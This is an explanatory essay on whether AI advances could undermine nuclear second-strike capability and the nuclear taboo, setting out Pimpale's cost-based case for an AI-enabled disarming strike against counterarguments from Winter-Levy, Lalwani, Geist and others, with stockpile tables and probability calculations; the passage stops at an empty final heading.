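# Whether AI can erode nuclear deterrence and the nuclear taboo, and how strategists have judged the danger

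## What deterrence, the nuclear taboo and the offence-defence balance rest on

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and none has used one in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945. Strategists usually attribute this to two restraints. Each major nuclear power could retaliate after a surprise attack, so attacking one would be close to suicidal, and over the decades leaders and publics have come to see the use of nuclear weapons as unthinkable. Specialists in nuclear strategy and in artificial intelligence now disagree about whether advances in AI could weaken either restraint. They disagree partly about what the technology will be able to do and partly about older questions of why deterrence works at all.

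### Deterrence and the second strike

Deterrence means dissuading an opponent from acting. A state can deter by punishment, threatening harm that would outweigh any gain, or by denial, making the action look likely to fail. A fortified border deters by denial. Nuclear deterrence relies mostly on punishment, because no country can reliably shoot down a large missile attack.

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described the effect in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on global risks. Winter-Levy said that contests between nuclear powers depend less on the balance of power than on which side cares more and will run the greater risk. Nuclear weapons leave plenty of room for coercion, but they limit how far it can go. The American economy is about fifteen times the size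 of Russia's, and American conventional forces are far stronger, yet Washington cannot push Moscow very far on the matters Russian leaders care about most, because Moscow can always raise the risk of nuclear war.

The threat works only if a state could still retaliate with devastating force after absorbing a nuclear attack, which strategists call a second-strike capability. This matters more than the number of warheads. A hundred warheads on a submarine that nobody can find are a stronger deterrent than a thousand at ten known airfields, where a first strike could destroy them all. Winter-Levy put the load of a single submarine at up to 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed even one submarine could still face devastating retaliation.

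Strategists disagree about how many weapons must survive an attack for deterrence to hold. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, a paper from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, describes an optimistic school which holds that even a vulnerable arsenal deters, because a small chance of retaliation is frightening enough. On that view, AI would have to make a disarming attack nearly certain to succeed before deterrence failed. Anyone who thinks more weapons must survive will worry about much smaller improvements in an attacker's tools.

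### How nuclear forces survive an attack

States protect their nuclear weapons by hardening them, hiding and moving them, and keeping many of different kinds. Long-range land missiles often sit in silos, which are underground shafts of reinforced concrete. A silo can withstand a near miss, but it cannot move and its location is known. Its owner may therefore plan to launch on warning, firing the missile after sensors detect an incoming attack but before it lands. Mobile launchers, which are trucks that carry and fire a ballistic missile, rely on movement and on cover such as netting, bridges and tunnels. Missile submarines, which carry nuclear ballistic missiles, can stay submerged for months in water that blocks radar almost completely. Bombers are easy targets on the ground and survive by dispersing or taking off in time. All of these forces depend on a nuclear command network, which consists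 of the sensors, communications and procedures that leaders use to detect an attack and order nuclear use.

Countries combine these methods differently. Most of the stockpile figures below are estimates for January 2026 from *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook. The Washington Times (2026) reported the American figure.

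| Country | Warheads in stockpile | Land | Sea | Air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | about 3,700 | missiles in silos | missile submarines | bombers; some bombs in Europe |
| Russia | about 4,400 | silos and mobile launchers | missile submarines | bombers |
| China | about 620 | silos and mobile launchers | missile submarines | bombers, with a new air-launched missile |
| Britain | stated ceiling of 260 | none | missile submarines | none yet; 12 nuclear-capable F-35A aircraft planned |

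Kristensen, Korda and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the United States had roughly 970 of its about 1,770 deployed warheads on submarines and 400 on land-based missiles. It has no mobile launchers on land, which Winter-Levy attributed to Americans' unwillingness to accept nuclear missiles on their highways. Russia and China rely heavily on truck-mounted launchers, so better tracking of vehicles would hurt them most. China also stores the great majority of its warheads apart from its missiles, and Kristensen and Korda think it may have deployed no more than 34. Britain has no other nuclear forces to rely on if submarines become easy to find.

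### Stability, and the balance of attack and defence

A counterforce strike targets an opponent's nuclear forces rather than its cities. Lalwani named three ways a state might escape retaliation: destroying the rival's whole arsenal in one strike, disabling its command network so that no order to fire gets through, or building missile defences that could stop any missiles that survived. Any of these would give an advantage to the side that struck first. Strategic stability means that neither side feels pressure to strike first, even in a crisis.

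*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018), a report for the American research institute RAND, divides stability into three parts. First-strike stability holds when no state can launch a surprise attack without fear of devastating retaliation. Crisis stability holds when leaders can manoeuvre through a confrontation without sliding into war. Arms-race stability holds when neither side has a military advantage it could exploit. These aims conflict, because swift, automatic retaliation is the best answer to a surprise attack but is likely to lead to disaster in a tense week of false alarms and signals.

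Geist and Lohn think AI could do damage without making nuclear war winnable, just by casting doubt on retaliation at some level of conflict. A nuclear power's promises to defend its allies are the most vulnerable, because they are already the hardest to believe. Doubt can lead to a pre-emptive attack, launched because an enemy attack seems imminent, or a preventive one, launched to stop a rival becoming stronger later.

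The offence-defence balance is a broader idea that describes how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending, for a given outlay. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave it its standard form in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978). In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety often make its neighbours less safe, so states that all want peace may still arm against each other. Jervis asked whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar a rival spends on attacking forces. He also asked whether defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. Where attack costs less than defence and the weapons look alike, fear alone can push both sides towards striking first.

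Jervis concluded that nuclear weapons create a situation resembling one in which defence has the advantage, even though nobody can defend a city against them. He reasoned that an attacker would face destruction in turn, so two rivals can both be secure at once, at fairly low cost. On this view, a submarine that can retaliate but cannot disarm anyone counts as defensive, while a shield over the population counts as offensive. By the same logic, a network of sensors that hunts submarines is offensive, though it destroys nothing itself. Much of the worry about AI concerns such systems.

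### The nuclear taboo

Fear of retaliation may not be the only thing that keeps leaders from using nuclear weapons. Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, defined the nuclear taboo as a de facto prohibition on using them first. The taboo is the shared belief that first use is illegitimate, which is distinct from the record of non-use, since that could have other causes. Tannenwald thought the belief stronger than an ordinary norm because it sets a clear line, with unknown and dreadful consequences for crossing it, and because leaders themselves treat it as a taboo. The taboo is not law. When she wrote, she could point to no treaty that explicitly outlawed the use of nuclear weapons, as one does for chemical weapons, and the nuclear powers had consistently voted against United Nations resolutions that called nuclear use illegal.

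Realists, who explain what states do by power and interest, see little in the nuclear taboo beyond prudence. They argue that leaders hold back because using the bomb would do them more harm than good. Tannenwald replied that interest cannot explain where the taboo came from. The United States resisted it for years because it wanted to keep the option of using nuclear weapons, while protest movements and non-nuclear states pressed for it. The stalemate between the superpowers became a factor only in the 1960s, after a tentative taboo had begun to form. Tannenwald also claimed that the taboo had restrained leaders when they had no retaliation to fear.

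That argument explains the taboo's origins better than its strength, since a sincere belief can still give way when first use offers a large enough advantage. But the two explanations have different implications if a technology removed the threat of retaliation. Restraint would disappear if it rested only on prudence, whereas some would survive if the taboo has force of its own.

### The kinds of AI in question

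"AI" covers several technologies in this debate. Image and signal recognition programs sort satellite pictures, radar returns and underwater sound, which could help an attacker find hidden forces. Decision aids process information and suggest options to commanders, who may trust the machine's output over their own judgement, a tendency called automation bias.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, produce text and computer code. The debate covers their use as possible advisers in a crisis, as tools for cyberattack, and as a possible help to people who want weapons of mass destruction (nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological). Researchers call that help uplift, and measure it by how much access to a model improves a person's success at a dangerous task, compared with other tools.

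AI that speeds up research is the hardest to assess, because its main effect might be an invention that nobody has foreseen. Winter-Levy distinguished this possibility from methods that extend what navies and air forces already do. The most discussed milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work, though definitions vary. Lalwani allowed that a very fast leap in AI could change the answer to whether AI can erode nuclear deterrence.

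Militaries are already bringing AI into nuclear work. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, written for the Arms Control Association, describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to put AI into command systems. Kristensen and Korda are more reserved. They think AI clearly contributes to many such systems, but report a working assumption, which secrecy makes hard to check, that it mainly supports maintenance, training and routine monitoring and is not used for launch authority, targeting or crisis advice.

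### How the dispute began

The fear that technology might undo the second strike is older than the current wave of AI. Lieber and Press (2006), in *The End of MAD?*, argued that mutual assured destruction, in which each side could destroy the other even after being hit, was coming to an end because American forces had improved, Russia's had decayed and China's were modernising slowly. They used a simple model of a nuclear exchange to conclude that the United States was on the verge of "nuclear primacy", the ability to disarm Russia and China of their long-range weapons with a first strike. *Speaking of nuclear primacy* (2006), an early response, stressed that this meant every Russian strategic launcher. Russian commentators reacted angrily and, according to *Beyond MAD* (Safranchuk 2006), found the argument flawed in logic and method, and irresponsible in its effect on relations with Washington.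 China is no longer modernising slowly, so at least one of the argument's premises no longer holds.

The same two scholars broadened their argument in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), now pointing to two trends, better accuracy and better sensing. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a Belfer Center policy brief they drew from the article, estimates that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017.

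One warhead aimed at each of 200 silos would have left about 182 standing in 1985 and would leave about 20 at the later figure. If every shot succeeds or fails independently, two warheads each would leave two silos on average, and the chance of leaving none would be 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13 per cent. Hardening has therefore lost most of its value, but destroying every silo remains unlikely with two warheads each. Whether two surviving missiles are enough to deter is a long-standing dispute.

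Silos are also easier to target than hidden forces, since an attacker knows where they are. Lieber and Press gave no comparable number for hidden forces, but they said that radar satellites, drones and ground sensors had improved greatly since the 1991 Gulf War, when the American-led coalition struggled to find Iraq's mobile missiles. Their brief listed AI as one of several technologies that compound the effect. They expected the strongest states to keep secure arsenals while weaker ones struggled to do so, and they urged Washington to improve its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its arsenal. Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *Correspondence*, objected that Lieber and Press's article gave no valid technical basis for thinking that American missile submarines were vulnerable.

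Geist and Lohn moved AI to the centre. Their report drew on three RAND workshops in May and June 2017, with 16, 19 and 15 participants from nuclear security, AI research and government, who looked ahead to 2040. It sorted the opinions into three camps:

- "Complacents" thought the dangerous tasks too hard for AI. Data would stay scarce, and telling real launchers from decoys might defeat any machine. The report warns that the workshops may have under-represented this view, because they attracted people with an unusual interest in AI safety.
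- "Alarmists" thought AI would make existing forces vulnerable or otherwise upset the balance, and some would never entrust any part of a nuclear decision to an algorithm. They added that a tracking system need only look effective to frighten a rival into striking first or building more weapons.
- "Subversionists" cared most about how easily an enemy could fool the AI. This could steady matters, if a state trusted its tricks to keep its launchers hidden. It could also unsettle them, if an attacker believed it could blind the other side's warning system.

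The labels are the report's own, and the first two are hardly neutral. The labels describe tendencies in a few days of discussion, not survey results.

The report's own contribution was a worked case on mobile launchers. A RAND model showed that even perfect knowledge of a launcher's position would not be enough to destroy it, since the truck can drive on while the weapon is in flight. An attacker would have to use many large warheads or station its weapons close by. Weapons that close would alarm a rival, but states could agree to keep them at a distance. Geist and Lohn concluded that AI might be destabilising because "it works just well enough to feed uncertainty". They largely excluded superintelligence, a machine intellect far beyond the human, because they thought it would either save or destroy humanity and so make nuclear strategy a side issue.

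### The setting in 2026

Arms control once limited how much damage such uncertainty could do. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (2026) recounts how treaties allowed the United States and Russia to make deep cuts in their Cold War stockpiles. The last of these treaties, New START, was signed in 2010 and capped the long-range nuclear forces that each side could deploy. It expired in February 2026 without a replacement. The official declarations of deployed forces made under it ended too, so outside analysts now have less to check their estimates against.

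The three largest nuclear powers are all renewing their arsenals. The United States is replacing its land missiles, submarines and bombers, but Kristensen and Korda put the new Sentinel land missile at least four years behind schedule and about 81 per cent over its original cost. Russia has nearly finished replacing its Soviet-era weapons, but its heavy Sarmat missile is more than eight years late and has failed most of its tests. China is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country. According to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), it could have at least as many intercontinental missiles as Russia or the United States by the end of the decade, though even with 1,000 warheads its stockpile would be only about a quarter the size of today's American or Russian one. Kimball wrote in September 2026 that the Trump administration had promised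 a new era of arms control when New START lapsed, but had not engaged constructively with Moscow or Beijing since.

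## The case that an AI lead could remove the threat of retaliation

New missiles and lapsed treaties affect how many nuclear weapons each side can deploy. Some analysts think AI could matter more than either, because a state far enough ahead in it might make a rival's arsenal unusable, whatever its size. They consider how AI would change the cost and speed of military engineering, and what would follow if only one side benefited. They do not claim that today's AI systems could make an arsenal unusable.

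### Three ways to escape retaliation

A state that relied on only one of the three methods Lalwani named (destroying the arsenal, blocking the order to fire, or intercepting whatever is launched) would need it to work almost perfectly. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum essay that takes the prospect of a decisive AI lead seriously, doubts that any of the three would work alone. An attacker would have to hit every silo, launcher, bomber and submarine at nearly the same moment, while the defender could buy cheap decoys. Command networks have so many backups that even a very successful attack on a country's leaders would probably only delay the order by minutes or hours. Interceptors are expensive and take years to deploy, and nuclear weapons can be delivered without missiles.

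The case is stronger when the methods are combined. Delaying the order to launch keeps missiles on the ground until the attacker can hit them. Destroying most of the arsenal leaves fewer missiles for interceptors to stop, and with good interceptors the attacker can tolerate missing a few on the ground.

Suppose a state has 1,000 warheads. An attack destroys 95 per cent of them, disruption of the command network prevents the launch of half the remaining 50, and interceptors stop 90 per cent of the other 25. Two or three get through. A single method would have to stop 99.75 per cent of the warheads to do as well. The percentages are illustrative, but they show why proof that one method would fall short does not much trouble people who hold this view.

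Multiplying the percentages assumes that the failures are independent, and they probably would not be. Warheads on the same submarine would survive or be destroyed together. An attacker that missed one submarine could face up to 200 warheads, by Winter-Levy's figure, and their launch would depend on a single crew receiving an order. A leak during the preparations would weaken all three methods at once, because an alerted defender would send submarines to sea, disperse its launchers and watch its sensors more closely.

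### Pimpale's argument from cost

The most developed version of the case is Govind Pimpale's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026). Pimpale, a computer scientist by training, works on AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. He lists six things an attacker must do: prevent launch on warning, destroy the submarines, destroy the mobile launchers, destroy the silos, stop whatever survives, and overcome the nuclear taboo. In his view, these requirements have protected deterrence because meeting them all, though physically possible, cost too much. AI would therefore only have to make known systems affordable, not invent anything fundamentally new.

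Pimpale's main tool is the cost-exchange ratio, a version of Jervis's comparison between the cost of one extra weapon and the cost of neutralising it. In his example, a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so whoever relies on interceptors loses the race. If a state with better AI could build interceptors for $100,000 while its rival still paid $1 million for each missile, the advantage would reverse. That would require a hundredfold fall in the interceptor's cost, but Pimpale's general forecast for military hardware is a tenfold fall by the mid-2030s, which would make the interceptor cost the same as the missile.

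Pimpale looked at the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, to show that large savings are possible. Research and development took 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration, including legal work and business development, took another 21 to 22 per cent. He regards most of both as mental work that AI could take over. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent went on production, which includes engineering as well as welding, assembly, materials and parts.

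On these figures, an AI that did all the research and administration for free would cut total costs to between a third and a half of their current level. A tenfold reduction would also require production to become about 70 to 80 per cent cheaper. Pimpale expects AI to provide part of that saving, because the price of a component includes its maker's research costs. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can sell for over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

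Pimpale's longer study, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, estimates the cost of the largest item, a shield of 100,000 interceptors in orbit. Pimpale assumes that each interceptor weighs a tonne, reusable rockets cut launch costs to $100 a kilogram, and AI and mass production cut the price of each interceptor to about $100,000. Launch and hardware would then cost $10 billion each, which a superpower could easily afford.

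The total depends heavily on those assumptions. Pimpale puts the current launch price at about $1,600 a kilogram and derives a cost of $0.9 million to $1.5 million per interceptor from an official US estimate made in 1988. At those prices, the shield would cost roughly $250 billion to $310 billion. More than half of the projected saving comes from cheaper launches, which a state behind in AI might also achieve.

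The claim that money is the only obstacle also fits some tasks better than others. Without AI, a state could already build satellites to track trucks. Finding submarines is harder, and Pimpale concedes that several possible methods face physical limits and that none would be decisive alone. The table gives his judgement of each military task.

| Task | Where AI would help | Pimpale's judgement |
|---|---|---|
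| Delaying a launch on warning | planning and cyber operations | largely possible already, and depends least on AI |
| Finding missile submarines | combining signals from many sensors; drones that steer themselves | difficult, but perhaps practical in two to four years for a state with a large lead |
| Finding mobile launchers | analysing images; speeding up manufacture | technically feasible, but the defender could respond within months |
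| Destroying silos with smaller warheads | better guidance | highly plausible |
| Intercepting the survivors | cheaper design and electronics | plausible in three to five years against a few dozen missiles, but not against an intact arsenal |

Pimpale accepts that building more weapons would help the weaker state at first, but thinks the benefit would fade. Past arms races ended in treaties because both sides found the cost too high, but a state whose costs keep falling gains from continuing.

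### Which assumptions carry the conclusion

Pimpale sets his scenario between 2032 and 2038. By then AI can do most programming and routine office work, though it need not be superintelligent, and either the United States or China is well ahead. Russia, which has no significant AI industry, appears mainly as a target. The leading state needs two to five years to break out, or turn its AI advantage into working military forces. In the version he considers most feasible, it then attacks without warning in peacetime.

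The date matters least. Faster or slower progress in AI would move the scenario without changing its logic.

Surprise in peacetime matters a great deal because most of the target's weapons are then easy to find. Mobile launchers sit in their garrisons, bombers stand on their airfields, and only some of the submarines are at sea. But surprise is hard to combine with missile defence. Pimpale writes that missile defence makes the scheme viable, and also that nobody could disguise a large deployment of interceptors. A rival that watched 100,000 of them go into orbit would probably raise its readiness and disperse its forces. An attacker that wanted surprise would therefore have to do without most of its missile defence.

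Pimpale recognises this conflict, but answers that the leading state could defeat each new countermeasure faster than its rival could invent the next one. His argument therefore depends most on the size and duration of the lead, and he says that the relative gap matters more than how capable AI becomes. He put the American lead over China at about seven months, far less than the two to five years he allows for breaking out. He expects the gap to widen, partly because governments will guard AI secrets more closely and partly because better AI speeds up AI development.

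The breakout time matters only relative to how quickly the target can respond. Pimpale expects a new submarine to take five to seven years even if AI does nearly all the design work, while new satellites might take one or two. A country that relies on submarines could therefore be exposed for years. A country with mobile launchers could protect them much sooner with covered routes and decoys, though at growing expense.

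Pimpale most doubts the assumption about manufacturing. AI may design a cheap interceptor quickly, but building hundreds of thousands to a reliable standard depends on workers' unwritten knowledge, which AI systems cannot easily learn. He also doubts that any government could coordinate such an attack across its armed services for months without a leak. If AI speeds up research but leaves factories much as they are, the leading state will have excellent designs but roughly the same forces as before.

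### When research outpaces submarines

Deterrence may have survived earlier inventions partly because they arrived slowly enough for rivals to adjust. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* imagines the United States acquiring fully developed intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarine. Washington would have been strongly tempted to strike before Moscow could spread its weapons across different kinds of forces.

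Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, argue in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that AI could take away that time to adjust. They say defence planning has relied on a country's weapons development keeping pace with the new options that science gives its adversaries. The United States develops weapons slowly. Construction of the first Columbia-class missile submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the navy plans to operate the class until late in the century. Even a modest change to a warhead typically takes a decade.

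Generous and colleagues argue that scientific progress is speeding up, citing fields that have advanced faster with AI than before. At the rate that programs for predicting protein structures improved between 1994 and 2016, they would not have matched AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, until the 2070s. AI also helped researchers identify nearly 400,000 new stable materials, while researchers using older methods had been finding about 2,500 a year.

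These results are striking, but they come from problems that suit computers, and none of them is a weapon. An adversary would still have to turn a discovery into equipment and deploy it. The comparison of timelines sets the adversary's research against America's production, but leaves out how long the adversary would take to build its new forces. Pimpale's two to five years would provide that estimate, if AI speeds up manufacturing as he hopes.

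Generous and colleagues also give a reason to expect more surprises. They estimate that a small team of experts might spend about a million dollars on one long-shot idea for breaking a code, whereas AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars. When checking an answer costs little, a state can keep trying ideas even if almost all of them fail. The researchers count finding new ways to identify undersea vehicles among the problems that suit this approach. That example is less convincing than code-breaking because a promising way to detect submarines would still need trials at sea.

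They know of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, though they add that a rival would keep one secret. They think the United States could probably always threaten an attacker with unacceptable harm by preparing many different ways to strike back, though this would risk a destabilising arms race. Their argument better supports the claim that today's forces could become obsolete than the claim that retaliation could become impossible.

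Generous and colleagues also think AI could make some attacks, such as sophisticated cyberattacks, much harder to trace. A country that cannot tell who attacked it does not know whom to punish, even if the attacker could not destroy, block or intercept its weapons.

### Weapons nobody has foreseen

Pimpale's scenario uses systems that engineers already understand. RAND researchers have raised the possibility of something entirely new. In March 2025 Jim Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, gave evidence to the cybersecurity subcommittee of the US Senate Armed Services Committee. His testimony drew on a paper he had written the month before with his RAND colleague Joel Predd. The five problems, as the reference site Longterm Wiki summarises them, are:

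- wonder weapons
- systemic shifts in power
- the spread of weapons of mass destruction
- AI systems that act as agents in their own right
- instability

Mitre's first warning, quoted in The Washington Times (2025), was that AGI might give the first state to develop it a significant advantage through "the sudden emergence of a decisive wonder weapon". He asked what the government would do if a company announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 per cent in the field. Such a model could upset the balance between attack and defence in cyberspace.

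Mitre presented such a weapon as a possibility for officials to plan for and did not forecast that it would appear. This scenario is harder to assess than Pimpale's, because critics can check a costing or a sensor's range but cannot show that an unspecified weapon is impossible. Specialists published by RAND disagree about the danger. Mitre later helped edit the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), in which the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not end the great powers' mutual vulnerability to nuclear attack.

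### What a lead would buy without a strike

A state that could disarm its rival might get what it wants without doing so. If the United States could disarm Russia, for example, the nuclear risk that now limits American pressure on Russia would fall mainly on Russia. Pimpale expects a state with this ability to have enormous leverage, since it could credibly threaten to win almost any war. In the open version of his scenario, the stronger state displays its new forces and the weaker state gives way without a fight.

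Pimpale uses a 1995 argument by Fearon to analyse the bargaining that might follow. War is costly, so rational states should usually prefer a settlement, but they may fail to reach one if they hide what they know or cannot trust each other to keep a promise. A state whose lead grows every year would want better terms than it could get by waiting, so its demands might look out of proportion to its present lead. Pimpale suggests they could include access to minerals, open markets, and the surrender of claims in space.

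The weaker state would also have to trust a partner that might soon be strong enough to break the agreement. Pimpale proposes that the stronger state put up collateral, such as older missile designs that the weaker state would receive if the stronger one cheated. A government close to military predominance might not agree to this.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a slower form of pressure, in which the leading state builds overwhelming conventional forces and demands one concession at a time, none of them worth a nuclear war. The essay acknowledges that nobody can reliably predict which demand a government will see as a threat to its survival, and that a mistake could start the war the strategy was meant to avoid.

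Its conclusion also depends on the target country. China could probably keep its deterrent, because its own AI industry would help it repair weaknesses as they appeared. Russia has a huge arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI, so it might decline economically and politically with its weapons intact, as the Soviet Union did. Smaller nuclear states would be the most exposed. On this account, nuclear weapons give a country time, which helps only if it can use that time to develop its own AI. This seriously qualifies Pimpale's scenario, because his central case is a contest between the United States and China.

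### What would have to be true

For an AI lead to remove the threat of retaliation, these conditions would have to hold together:

- One state stays far enough ahead of a nuclear-armed rival to design, build and deploy new forces before the rival catches up by its own research or by theft.
- AI makes production much faster and cheaper, as well as design.
- Sensors locate nearly every missile submarine at the same time, including those in deep water or under ice. They must also find mobile launchers if the rival has dispersed them.
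- Disruption of the command network buys enough time, although the attacker cannot rehearse against the real one without risking discovery.
- Interceptors can stop the full salvo of at least one submarine that the attacker missed.
- The rival's cheaper answers, such as decoys, a higher state of alert and other means of delivery, come too late or do too little.

An attacker's leaders would also need enough confidence to risk their own cities on a plan that nobody had tested as a whole. Coercion requires less certainty, because a government may back down once it doubts that its weapons would survive an attack.

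## The case that nuclear deterrence will survive AI

Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that any government could be confident enough to try a disarming strike. They made the argument in Foreign Affairs and developed it in an interview 80,000 Hours posted in March 2026. They accept that AI may make nuclear forces easier to find, but think this will still fall short of what an attacker needs, because the target will respond and nobody can know in advance whether a strike would work.

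### Every weapon at once

Destroying nine targets out of ten would be a great success in most military operations, but a nuclear attacker that did so would still leave Russia with about 440 warheads and China with about 62, based on 2026 stockpile estimates. Getting much better at tracking one kind of weapon also helps the attacker little if the other kinds stay hidden. Winter-Levy concludes that the attacker carries nearly all the burden, while the defender only has to create enough doubt.

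A state can sometimes raise an attacker's doubts at little expense. Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025), in *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence*, list netting over roads, decoy trucks, fewer radio signals and faster launchers, which enlarge the area that an attacker must strike. A state could also use its own AI to plant false information in channels that American intelligence monitors. Most of these measures do not require AI as good as the attacker's, which matters most for Russia. Pimpale replies that the leading state would outpace each countermeasure. That is plausible when software competes with software, but less so for a faster launcher, which widens the search area whatever software the attacker runs. The added speed would stop helping only if sensors could track the launcher continuously.

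The attacker also cannot rehearse the whole attack, because although a navy can practise following one submarine, a full trial against a rival's forces would look like the start of a war. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Lalwani imagined officials telling an American president that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to believe that the system had seen through every decoy, and then launch hundreds or even thousands of nuclear weapons based on that belief.

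Winter-Levy added that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union when only Americans had the bomb, partly because leaders thought the public would not tolerate it. The precedent is loose, since Washington then faced no nuclear arsenal it might have wanted to destroy. He also pointed to American defeats in Vietnam and Afghanistan as evidence that superior technology does not guarantee political control. Those wars show how hard it is to govern a hostile country, but forcing a disarmed government to give up a disputed territory might be much easier.

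### AI that helps the hider

Edward Geist, a co-author of the 2018 RAND report, goes further in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023). He argues that computers, however powerful they become, cannot be counted on to let a commander see everything on the battlefield. American officers have hoped since the 1991 Gulf War that enough sensors and computers would make this possible. In 1996 the head of the US Air Force predicted that, in the first quarter of the 21st century, it would become possible to find and target anything that moved on the earth's surface.

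*More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin 2025), a review of the book, gives two reasons why more data may not be enough to track an enemy's nuclear forces. The first is that some of the data will be wrong, because sensors fail and enemies lie. An analyst therefore needs a theory of which data to ignore, and cannot get it from the same doubtful data. The second comes from computational complexity, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Any set of sensor readings fits many possible arrangements of forces. More readings rule some of them out, but the computer has to reconcile each new reading with all the others. That work can grow faster than the available computing power, so the answer may come too late, after the launchers have moved.

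Lin, a researcher at Stanford University, sees limits to the second reason. The mathematical result covers the worst case, and commanders may face easier ones. Computers can also often find a nearly optimal answer with far less computation. That would satisfy most commanders, though a nearly complete list of targets is a poor basis for a disarming strike. Still, nobody has shown that finding a few hundred trucks is a worst case. Winter-Levy was unsure whether he would go as far as Geist.

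The argument about deception is stronger, because it does not depend on a theorem. Karadeniz (2025), in a review also titled *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, describes Geist's "fog-of-war machines" as systems of deception that combine AI-made forgeries with false signals and tricks against radar. Lin explains why the defender may have the advantage. A state knows its own launchers and submarines better than any enemy does, so it can simulate an attack on them and test which countermeasures work. The attacker must plan without knowing what those countermeasures are. Militaries countered past inventions in similar ways. Air forces answered radar by jamming it, scattering metal strips to confuse it and flying low, and missile forces answered interceptors with multiple warheads and decoys.

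Iskander Rehman, writing for the US Military Academy's Modern War Institute, points to the war in Ukraine, where both armies use decoys that imitate the appearance, heat and radar signature of real equipment. He expects AI to extend the practice, for instance with underwater drones that imitate a missile submarine. He thinks AI will speed up the old contest between hiding and finding, and that any lead will be brief and hard to measure.

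A world full of deception might not be stable. The techniques that hide a submarine could also be used to corrupt a warning system or impersonate an officer in the chain of command. Rehman thinks constant uncertainty could lead states to build more weapons and spy more aggressively, but also make them less willing to strike first. He quotes Geist's admission that "it is far from obvious what its consequences may be".

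### The arithmetic of a perfect strike

Destroying all of an enemy's hidden forces is difficult, by the same calculation as for the 200 silos. If each attack succeeds or fails independently, an attacker with a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of ten submarines has about a 60 per cent chance of destroying them all.

| Targets | Chance of destroying each | Chance of destroying all | Average number that survive |
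|---|---|---|---|
| 10 submarines | 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 10 submarines | 99% | 90% | 0.1 |
| 100 mobile launchers | 99% | 37% | 1 |
| All 110 together | 99% | 33% | 1.1 |

To have a 99 per cent chance of destroying all 110, the attacker would have to miss each one no more than about once in 11,000 attempts. No military could show that it had achieved that rate without the tests that Winter-Levy and Lalwani say are impossible.

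Pimpale defines a successful strike as one that destroys almost all of the enemy's weapons and leaves the enemy unable to do unacceptable damage, so a few weapons can survive. If an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, the chance that no more than two survive is about 92 per cent. An attacker with good missile defences might accept those odds. There is much less room for error with submarines, because a single surviving submarine carries so many warheads.

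### How large the prize would have to be

A leader must also weigh the odds against what is at stake. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a formula for this, as a contrast to a model of the race for AGI. The attacker wins a prize worth V if the strike succeeds, which happens with probability p. If the strike fails, retaliation costs D. The attack itself costs I in either case. The expected gain is therefore pV − (1 − p)D − I. Tan takes the value of waiting to be about zero, so attacking pays only when the prize exceeds this threshold:

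V = (I + (1 − p)D) / p

Suppose retaliation would do the attacker 1,000 units of harm and the attack itself would do 1 unit. With a 90 per cent chance of success, the prize must be worth more than about 112 units to justify attacking. At 99 per cent, the threshold is about 11. An attack on the ten submarines, at 95 per cent each, has a 60 per cent chance of complete success, which raises the threshold to about 670. For the hundred launchers it is about 1,700, well above the harm from retaliation.

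These figures support Winter-Levy and Lalwani. Even with a 90 per cent chance of success, the prize would have to be worth more than a tenth of the harm that retaliation would do to the attacker's country, and few disputes between states are worth that much. But the threshold falls tenfold between 90 and 99 per cent. If AI could raise an attacker's confidence by that much, a strike that had looked absurd might look merely reckless. A government that believed it could win lasting dominance might also value the prize at far more than 112.

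The assumption about waiting matters as much as the odds. Any loss that leaders expect from holding back is subtracted from the numerator of the formula. At a 90 per cent chance of success, a government that expected to lose 100 units by waiting would need a prize of only about 1. Leaders might fear such a loss if they saw a rival pulling ahead in AI. Winter-Levy argued that even then the risk of retaliation should weigh more heavily on them and encourage caution, because they know what a nuclear war would look like, whereas the consequences of losing a race to AGI are vague.

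### When failures come together

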